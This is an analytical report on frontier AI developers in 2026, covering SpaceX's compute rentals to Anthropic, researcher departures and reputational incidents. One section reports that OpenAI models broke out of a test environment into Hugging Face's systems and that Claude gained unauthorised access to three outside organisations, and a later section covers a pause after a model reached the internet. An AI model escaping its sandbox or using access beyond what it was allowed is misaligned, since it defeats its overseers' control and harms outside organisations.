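Losing Anthropic would cost SpaceX more than losing any other customer. At full price, the three tenants pay about $50 billion a year, including $37 billion from Anthropic. In the second quarter, when the first contract had just begun, one customer already provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That is about $1.5 billion, nearly all of the quarter's income from renting out compute, so the customer must be Anthropic.

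SpaceX would keep the chips, however, and could probably find another tenant quickly. Over the summer, its managers discussed leasing capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. In late November, Musk said that Google wanted more capacity, Kowalski (2026) reported in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*. The greater danger to SpaceX is a fall in prices. If a new tenant paid only what Cleanview considers normal, the same capacity would earn about a quarter as much, and existing tenants could use the notice period to demand a lower price.

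If SpaceX gave notice instead, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace a substantial part of its capacity. Neither company has published the size of the enlarged deal, but we can estimate it roughly from the price. Google pays about $3,300 a month per H100e, if its chips are GB200s. Anthropic's first contract cost up to about $4,500 a month per H100e, depending on how much of Colossus 2 it included. At those prices, $3.1 billion a month would rent between 700,000 and 940,000 H100e, perhaps 15–20% of what Anthropic would have with 5 GW.

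Losing this much compute would set Anthropic's models back by about a month, by the earlier formula for turning a compute gap into a lag. Its customers would notice the loss sooner, as Anthropic might have to tighten the limits on Claude Code that it relaxed when it first announced the deal. Anthropic would save $37 billion a year but would have to spend much of that on replacement chips.

Google has millions of its own chips, so it would lose little. Reflection AI is in the weakest position because, as a young company, it would struggle to find so many of Nvidia's newest chips within three months.

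### How much is left for Grok

The same prices give a rough estimate of SpaceXAI's remaining compute. Once SpaceX has delivered everything, the three tenants should be using between 1.0 and 1.3 million H100e. The two Memphis sites had about 1.76 million in late November. That would leave between 500,000 and 740,000 for Grok, compared with about 640,000 at the end of 2025. SpaceX's own developers may therefore have gained almost no compute, even though the company has more than doubled its fleet in a year.

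OpenAI, by contrast, should have about 7 million H100e at the end of 2026. If SpaceXAI has 600,000, the lag formula gives:

12 months × log(7 / 0.6) / log(12) ≈ 12 months

Taking back every rented chip would reduce this lag to a little under seven months, still outside the frontier-competitive range. The formula was only moderately good at predicting how far behind SpaceXAI was in 2026, and new buildings could change the totals quickly. But the formula suggests that SpaceXAI can't return to the frontier just by ending the contracts. It would also have to build faster than its rivals again or get much more out of each chip.

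### The cuts of autumn 2026

In August, the same month he publicised Grok 4.6's shared first place, Musk briefly renamed a group chat with hundreds of engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He posted data there showing that the company was behind its rivals, and told some engineers to justify their chip use every week. He also warned that anyone who wasted GPUs could lose their job. Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, links this threat to the billions that tenants pay for the same capacity. The Information's headline for Musk's first speech to Cursor's staff that month was "Grok Is Falling Behind".

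By November, Musk was telling employees that SpaceX could earn more by renting out its computing capacity than by using all of it for its own AI products. The accounts support this. SpaceX's AI revenue in the second quarter was $2.56 billion, of which $1.6 billion came from the new cloud contracts. The rest of the AI business, including Grok, brought in less than $1 billion.

SpaceX closed or shrank several projects:

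- In September it shut down its "AI girlfriend" project, which offered animated characters that users could talk to.
- During the autumn it moved resources out of Digital Optimus, a joint project with Tesla to train Grok as an AI office worker. Early work had included teaching it to play the video games *Diablo* and *League of Legends*.
- In November it disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, which generates images and video.

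Michael Nicolls, who runs the AI business, told staff that the last change would direct resources to the most important work. He also said repeatedly at a meeting that SpaceX trailed Anthropic. The Tesla engineers on Digital Optimus moved to Grok's main model and its coding abilities, so at least that cut put more people on the core work.

### Retreat, or income for a return

When the first contract appeared, some observers thought that Musk was giving up on AI. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) suggested that xAI might be "waving the white flag" by renting its chips to a company that Musk had called "evil" less than three months earlier. The later, much larger contracts and the tiny pretraining team fit this interpretation. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that the servers are valuable even without Grok, because a rival is willing to rent them.

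SpaceX told investors that it could take back rented capacity for its own projects if needed, and Musk called the Anthropic deal short-term. SpaceX was also training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 in May. Its largest commitment to its own models is the purchase of Cursor. In April it obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion, with a $10 billion payment due if it decided not to, and by August it had completed the purchase. Some xAI staff had been using Claude for programming because Grok wasn't good enough, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026). The purchase suggests that SpaceX intends to keep developing its own models, although Cursor also has a business of its own.

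The rent is large enough to pay for a return to the frontier. SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI capital projects in the second quarter, according to S&P Global (2026), or about $63 billion a year at that pace. Full rent from the three tenants would cover about four-fifths of that annual spending, before running costs. In November SpaceX announced $74 billion of new data centres in Arizona and Texas, which would provide nearly 2 GW at average costs. The AI business's loss fell from $2.47 billion in the first quarter to $1.26 billion in the second, as the first rent arrived.

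But high rents also make it more expensive for SpaceXAI to return to the frontier. At Google's price, SpaceXAI gives up about $100,000 a year in rent for every chip it keeps for Grok, or about $10 billion a year for a training cluster of 100,000 chips. SpaceX now has public shareholders and a target of $100 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and its managers expect compute rental to contribute most to near-term growth. They would have to turn down guaranteed income for a model that might again come out months behind its rivals.

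The evidence so far suggests that SpaceXAI has narrowed its effort rather than abandoned it. It is still training models and has concentrated its staff on coding and agents, where Grok 4.6 did well. But it has rented most of its new capacity to the developers it needs to catch up with. The Arizona and Texas sites will help Grok only if SpaceX keeps a large share of their capacity for its own researchers and has enough researchers to use it.

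## Staff: what researchers add to compute, and what their loss costs

In May 2026 SpaceXAI had more than 168,000 H100 equivalents for each member of its pretraining team, and Grok was still behind. Few people have experience training a frontier model, and developers offer them pay more typical of professional athletes, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The cost of compute helps explain this pay. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute this year, a researcher who makes its chips 1% more productive is worth $500 million.

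### What skilled staff do

Researchers decide which experiments to run. These choices matter because experiments take up most of the research budget, and they are hard to get right because small tests can be misleading.

Engineers keep large training runs going. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every 3.1 hours. If the chips in a larger cluster failed at the same rate, then:

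time between interruptions with 100,000 chips = 3.1 hours × 16,384 / 100,000 ≈ 30 minutes

Meta's engineers still kept the cluster doing useful work more than 90% of the time by saving the model's state often and finding faulty parts quickly.

Training can also go wrong when all the hardware works. While Google was training PaLM, a large language model from 2022, the training loss jumped on about 20 occasions. After each jump, the engineers returned to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before it and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. The same data caused no jump when they trained on it from a different saved copy, so cleaning the data beforehand wouldn't have prevented the problem.

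Staff choose and filter the training text, and write the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning. This data work is less visible than model design, but the experiments by Patel and Han suggest it may be worth more.

Experienced staff also remember what failed, which companies rarely publish. Suppose a team needs ten experiments, each using the same amount of compute, to find one method that works. A new colleague who already knows which nine fail can save the team 90% of that compute. This knowledge loses value as methods change, so a rival gains most from hiring someone who has just finished working on a frontier model.

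### Why researchers follow the chips

Besides pay, researchers want computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to choose their technical approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Long waits for chips reduce how much a researcher learns in a year. While recruiting in 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "industry-leading levels of compute" and hand-delivered soup to some researchers, according to Epoch AI.

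How many extra chips would make up for a lost researcher depends on how easily one can replace the other. Suppose that research output follows this simple formula:

output = √(staff × compute)

Halving the staff then cuts output by 29%, and doubling the compute restores it. But if every experiment needs a fixed amount of a skilled person's attention, halving the staff halves the output, and extra chips don't help. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which is true, using data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. They got opposite answers depending on whether they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, so it is still unknown how far extra compute can make up for lost researchers.

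### Meta's fall

Meta was close to the frontier in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, but it then fell behind despite having ample hardware. By mid-2025, 11 of the 14 researchers who wrote its first Llama paper, published in 2023, had left. Two of them had helped found Mistral, a French competitor.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and many developers found them disappointing. Their reception worsened because of a dispute over LMArena, a public leaderboard (now called Arena) where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered a version of Maverick tuned for conversation, which came second. The ordinary version, the only one people could download, came 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, but LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

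*Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a separate allegation that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions. Meta denied training on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks.

Meta postponed a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, and never released it. Analysts at SemiAnalysis blamed technical decisions and poor coordination. Behemoth's design split long texts into blocks, which made it harder for the model to connect ideas in different blocks. Partway through training, the team also changed its data source and how the model divided work among its internal "experts". Meta had enough chips for the run, and more chips would not have fixed these mistakes.

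### The hiring campaign

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence and at least eight OpenAI researchers, one of whom became the new division's chief scientist. In October it cut about 600 jobs elsewhere in its AI division, and LeCun left soon afterwards to start a company.

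Some of the recruits didn't stay long, and at least two returned to OpenAI within weeks. Andrew Tulloch, one of the industry's highest-paid employees, decided to leave in 2026 but waited for Meta to launch its Muse assistant in September, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed in October that an arrangement with a team from Virtue AI, a safety start-up, hadn't "worked out as planned". Meta had dismissed the team after about three months and blamed a clash of working styles, according to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026).

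Meta has been able to replace people, though. In August it hired Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab and then returned to OpenAI, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

### How far Meta bought back its place

The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It scored 52 on an index that combines several benchmarks, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick at its launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Artificial Analysis is an independent benchmarking company. Its later results, in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and a September article by Artificial Analysis (2026), track Meta's recovery:

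| Month of 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Models ahead of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 (61), Claude Fable 5 (60), GPT-5.6 Sol (59), Kimi K3 (57) and, by one point, GPT-5.5 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 |

Artificial Analysis revises its index, so the scores don't measure Meta's progress directly. The original Muse Spark scored 52 on the April version but 43 on the August one. The rankings are more informative. In September, only Anthropic ranked above Meta.

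Meta released a larger model, Muse Wonder, in October. Wang called it and a stronger version "true frontier models", but Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, noted that independent tests still had to confirm Meta's results. The tests since then are mixed:

- **General ability.** In late October, on a new version of the index, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58. The announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026) put Gemini 4 Argon next at 50. If the ranking included Muse Wonder, Meta's model was at least eight points behind the leader.
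- **Office work.** On multi-step tasks such as analysis and presentations, Muse Wonder beat Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon by 50 points but was 19 behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).
- **User votes.** Muse Wonder was third on Arena in mid-November, 15 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, as IT之家 reported.
- **Judgement in programming.** In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of tests that includes choosing software designs and spotting hidden risks, Muse Wonder scored 16.1% on that part and the leader 50.6%. Surge competes with Scale AI, but Gemini 4 Argon got the same score as Muse Wonder.

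Meta therefore went from far behind to near the frontier in about 15 months. It did so partly with better methods. Meta said that Muse Spark could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, according to Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. At the industry's usual rate, about threefold a year, a tenfold gain is worth:

log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years of normal progress

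Meta made this gain in one year. Some of it probably came from adopting known methods, since Muse Spark is a reasoning model and Maverick was not.

The new staff don't account for all of Meta's improvement. According to Epoch AI, the laboratory probably had a larger share of Meta's chips by May 2026 than in mid-2025. Meta also trained Muse Wonder at its gigawatt-scale Prometheus site. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that the stronger version of the model did better on unfamiliar tasks than its scores on familiar ones would predict, and attributes this to a larger pretrained model. Most likely, the new team fixed Meta's methods and then used the company's chips to scale them up.

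Meta has thus used money and compute to get close to the leaders, and it also competes on price. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) claims that Muse Ember matches the best score of Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. It is less certain that Meta can stay close to the leaders, since the October results suggest that it lost ground again when its rivals released new models.

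### Retention and flows between laboratories

What a developer loses when staff leave depends on who goes. When one engineer leaves, colleagues usually know most of what that engineer knew. A founder who leaves may also take investors, recruits and the authority to settle technical disputes. If a whole team leaves, the developer may have nobody who can repeat the team's work.

Most data measure ordinary turnover. The investment firm SignalFire calculated how many of the staff each company had hired over two years were still there, as Fortune (2025) reported. Zeki Data, a British company, compared hires with departures among 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies:

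| Developer | Recent hires who stayed (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

Combined with Zeki's figures for staff growth since 2022, which are 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, these ratios give a rough annual rate of departures:

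departures / staff at start of year = growth / (hires per departure − 1)

OpenAI: 97% / 4.7 ≈ 21%

Anthropic: 152% / 21 ≈ 7%

OpenAI may have lost about a fifth of its research and engineering staff in a year while it was setting most of the capability records. This estimate is rough because it combines a multi-year growth rate with a one-year ratio. A growing company can absorb that much turnover.

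Staff have been moving to Anthropic for some time. In SignalFire's data, engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, after these figures came out, so its staff may have contributed to its rise. But people also join companies they expect to do well, especially if they can get shares before a stock-market listing.

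### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI came closest to losing all its staff at once in November 2023, when more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within five days. The next year OpenAI lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and its chief research officer, Bob McGrew. John Schulman, a co-founder, left for Anthropic. By the end of 2024 only three of the 11 founders remained. Meta recruited more of OpenAI's researchers in 2025.

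Despite this, OpenAI stayed at the frontier. It introduced reasoning models in September 2024, the month Murati resigned, and set ten capability records over the next two years.

The departures may still have damaged OpenAI's pretraining. SemiAnalysis calls GPT-4.5, from February 2025, a failure and GPT-5.5, from spring 2026, OpenAI's first new scale-up of pretraining since. That gap fits gw's account of two poor years for pretraining at OpenAI. The timing matches the departures, but there is no direct evidence that they caused the gap. Departures hurt OpenAI more clearly by strengthening a rival. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and its models now compete with OpenAI's for first place.

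Google DeepMind is a more recent test. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. In August DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, started a company with three other senior researchers, and Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab. Current and former staff told Nolan that the reasons for the departures included rivals' pay, low morale and a shift from open-ended research towards products. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

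DeepMind probably hired more language-model and multimodal specialists than it lost, though the new ones may have been less experienced. Zeki called the change a net loss because these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of new staff. But at two hires per departure, DeepMind would have hired about 31 specialists for every 19 who left.

In late October, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Much of the work on the model probably took place before the departures, so its ranking doesn't prove they were harmless. Any damage would more likely appear in 2027 models.

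### Thinking Machines Lab and Alibaba's Qwen

Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati founded in 2025, raised $2 billion before it had a product. Four of its co-founders left within a year. Tulloch went to Meta, Barret Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and Lilian Weng left in July. Young companies struggle to match the cash larger ones offer, and their shares are riskier (Fortune, 2026).

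Thinking Machines still releases models. In November its small Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, a good result for its size, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The company had never reached the frontier, so we can't tell from its staff departures what it takes for a developer to lose its place there. The departures may have reduced its chances of reaching the frontier, but its small supply of compute would have done so too.

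Alibaba's Qwen team was in a strong position when its technical leader, Lin Junyang, resigned in March 2026 and other senior members left at about the same time. That August, Alibaba ranked just ahead of Google on Epoch AI's index. Willison called Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" because it scored within a point of Chinese models with 28 and 63 times as many parameters. In mid-November the larger Qwen 3.8 Max was 25th on Arena, but only three points behind the best Chinese model. Alibaba had kept its chips, its data and a large staff, and it showed little sign of decline eight months after the departures.

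### The hiring deals of 2024

Three smaller developers fared much worse when they lost their leaders and core staff at the same time. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees, and paid the company about $650 million, largely to license its models. In June Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and about two-thirds of its staff. In August Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI and hired Shazeer, a former Google researcher, along with another founder and about 30 colleagues.

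All three companies stopped trying to build frontier models. Character.AI kept about 100 of its 130 employees, so who left mattered more than how many. But a shortage of compute was also part of the cause. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have required raising a lot of money, and its leaders left for a company that could pay for the chips.

The buyers' results also varied. Google returned to the frontier, but it already had thousands of researchers and its own chips. Microsoft and Amazon had plenty of hardware too, but neither was among the top five developers in August 2026. Google's deal brought Shazeer back, but for less than two years.

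Compute and money therefore affect how well a developer survives departures. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba could replace people quickly because they could still offer recruits large projects. A start-up that loses its founders may find it harder to raise money for chips, which makes it harder to hire.

### When AI writes the code

AI could make developers less dependent on their staff. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI, and notes that Anthropic warns it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Axios reports that some researchers already worry that automation will weaken their bargaining power.

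Hiring data so far show little sign that AI has reduced demand for technical staff. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, yet in 2025 the company hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left. Much of the hiring data predates the best coding agents, so demand may still fall.

For now, AI is better at writing code than at deciding what is worth building. When models designed AI evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful, and the leading model in Surge's test of programming judgement scored only about half the available points. If agents take over routine work while people still choose the experiments, each person will direct more compute. With a $50 billion budget, 1,000 researchers direct an average of $50 million each, and 100 would direct $500 million each. Losing one of those 100, or employing one with poor judgement, would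 do correspondingly more damage.

Agents could also make departures less damaging, because they can record every experiment, including the failures, and a new employee can search those records for what a former colleague would have remembered. But good records would also increase a developer's losses if someone took them to a competitor.

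## Reputational incidents and whether they change a developer's standing

A scandal can drive away staff, customers, investors or officials. It affects a developer's place at the frontier only if the damage reaches its chips, its researchers or its freedom to train and release models. There are six main routes:

| Route | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|
| Lost customers and revenue | Cancelled contracts, or slower growth than rivals had in the same months |
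| Bans and fines | A long block in a large market, or a fine that is large compared with the compute budget |
| Lost government contracts | Cancelled awards, or agencies moving work to other models |
| Dearer capital | A lower valuation, higher interest or a failed funding round |
| Refused building permits | An official decision that cites the incident |
| Lost staff | More resignations or refused job offers, with the incident as the stated reason |

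Comparing a developer's figures from before and after an incident can be misleading, because the developer keeps releasing models and raising money in the meantime. Comparing them with rivals' figures over the same months is more useful, where those figures exist.

The incidents below have little to do with permits. SpaceXAI's permit disputes near Memphis are about pollution, and local opposition to data centres affects every developer.

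### Grok's posts and images

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic comments on X, the social network that Grok's developer owns. The developer, then called xAI, deleted the posts, apologised and blamed a software change that had been active for about 16 hours.

The clearest loss, a government contract, was temporary. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, dropped Grok from a planned deal after the posts, according to Wired. It signed a deal for Grok in September. Six days after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI for up to $200 million.

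xAI's revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2025, to $107 million, Bloomberg reported. This doesn't prove that the posts did no harm. xAI released Grok 4 the day after them, and the new model may have attracted more subscribers than the scandal drove away.

The second scandal was more serious. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person, sometimes a child, and get back a sexualised version. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample.

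Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026, but all three had restored access by early February. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, and the European Commission both opened investigations in January. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Nine months later, Ofcom was still publishing updates on the case, most recently in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

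The problem continued after xAI promised to fix it, as IBTimes UK reported in June in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

SpaceX could afford even the maximum British fine. Its second-quarter revenue was about $7.7 billion, or $31 billion a year at that pace. If Ofcom counted all of SpaceX's revenue and not just X's, the maximum fine would be about $3.1 billion. SpaceX spends that much on AI capital projects in 18 days.

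Usage and funding both rose during the scandal. Grok's share of the US chatbot market went from 14% in December 2025 to 17.8% in January 2026, Reuters reported, citing the research firm Apptopia. On 6 January xAI announced $20 billion of new funding at a reported valuation of about $230 billion, twice its value in March 2025. Investors had probably agreed the terms before the worst of the publicity. But SpaceX bought xAI a month later and raised $85.7 billion in its June share sale, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. SpaceX also has a successful rocket business, so its share sale is weaker evidence about Grok.

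SpaceXAI lost ground in 2026, but its weaknesses predated the image scandal. Grok had never set a record on Epoch AI's index, and xAI had used less than half of Colossus 1 in 2025. Several founders left within weeks of the scandal, but accounts of their departures are mostly about weak results and Musk's reorganisation. The dispute over Llama 4's leaderboard entry is a similar case, because the model was nearly twelve points behind the leader anyway.

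The images may have contributed to SpaceX's decision to disband the Grok Imagine team shortly before an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Managers gave a different reason. Legal risk would also have been a good reason, but there is no direct evidence that it played a part.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides then disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use the model for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated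 the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought it was reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and prevent contractors from using it for defence work.

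Anthropic's executives described the damage in court filings in March, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises:

- **Defence contracts.** Anthropic expected to lose more than $150 million of annual revenue immediately.
- **A partner's switch.** One partner moved a project for the US Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model, which removed more than $100 million of expected sales.
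- **Financial companies.** The dispute disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and another halved a $10 million one.
- **Worried customers.** More than 100 business customers asked about the consequences of working with Anthropic.

Anthropic's evidence of lost business is unusually good because it identifies particular contracts, and at least one customer gave the dispute as its reason. But Anthropic was asking a court to stop the designation, so it had a motive to stress the harm. Even if every disrupted deal failed, the losses would total about $450 million.

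Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the end of May, according to Particle News. That is growth of about 40% a month, at least as fast as before the designation. The dispute may even have attracted some customers, since Claude's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart at the end of February.

Anthropic might have grown faster still without the designation. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, warned that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", depending on how broadly customers interpreted them. Suppose the loss was $3 billion, or about 6% of what Anthropic will probably earn this year, and that its compute fell by the same share. By the earlier lag formula:

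365 days × log(1 / 0.94) / log(12) ≈ 9 days

Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. But defence work was too small a part of Anthropic's sales for this loss to threaten its place at the frontier.

### Export restrictions and the warnings to investors

In June, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Officials later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Such restrictions could do much more damage than the loss of one customer's contract because they affect every customer's access to Anthropic's best models. If they had lasted six months, Anthropic would have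 been selling older models while its rivals released new ones.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar actions could happen again. It also says the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages describe risks, and lists possible nationalisation and the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the most striking. Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

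These warnings describe possible problems and are not evidence that any have occurred. A company can face legal claims if it leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers have good reason to include unlikely ones.

Rao also predicted in March that the designation would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, but there is little sign that it has. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, about $965 billion in May and roughly $1.4 trillion at its listing in November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* called the share sale a record, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price.

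Tangermann (2026) notes in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that some observers had expected a valuation of $2 trillion. At that valuation, the same shares would have raised about $40 billion more, enough to build another gigawatt of data centres. Political risk can account for only part of the difference, because investors were also worried about interest rates, the cost of data centres and Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

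### Agents that acted outside their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October. It had decided that the documents they had published voluntarily weren't sufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI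 and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

The legal basis is uncertain, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the companies may still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so even without further growth it would earn about $50 billion over the year:

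3% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

That is about two weeks of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure. An order restricting its models in the EU, which the Act also allows, would be a much greater threat.

Anthropic's growth slowed after the July disclosures, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to its models and to competition from OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident the same month and still gained ground on Anthropic, which suggests that such incidents were not driving customers away.

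Anthropic reported that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with it over the year to September, over 12 times as many as a year earlier. Any departures would be slow to show up in this figure, because a customer that left in August could still have spent enough earlier in the year to count.

An analyst interviewed by Morningstar expects such incidents to become more damaging as agents gain access to more systems, leading to lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and slower deployment. The analyst also mentions lost trust among business customers, which could hurt Anthropic more than its rivals because safety is central to its brand.

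That brand also attracts researchers. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher named Coxon resigned and accused frontier developers of "gambling with our lives", Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported. The State of AI reported that Coxon had joined earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and thought its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors pressed ahead. A single resignation doesn't establish a trend, and this one concerned the race between developers more than any particular incident. Zeki's hiring figures for Anthropic are for 2025, so they can't show whether the events of 2026 affected its hiring.

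### What a pause costs

The incidents affected research more directly when developers chose to stop work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In August it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios.

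If the September pause had stopped all of OpenAI's progress for 11 days while its rivals continued, OpenAI would have fallen 11 days further behind them, or a little over a third of a month. On Epoch AI's index:

14 points a year × 11 / 365 ≈ 0.4 points

If the August pause also counts as a complete stop, the total rises to 25 days, or a loss of about one point. Both figures are well within the margin of error for a single model, so the loss would not show up in any public ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.2 slightly in mid-November, but that could have many causes.

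The actual delay was probably shorter, because the September pause applied to the most capable models and left staff free to run smaller experiments, prepare data and analyse earlier results. But restarting a large training run takes time. Idle chips could also have been expensive. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so 11 days of its whole fleet would cost about $1.5 billion, although chips serving customers kept working.

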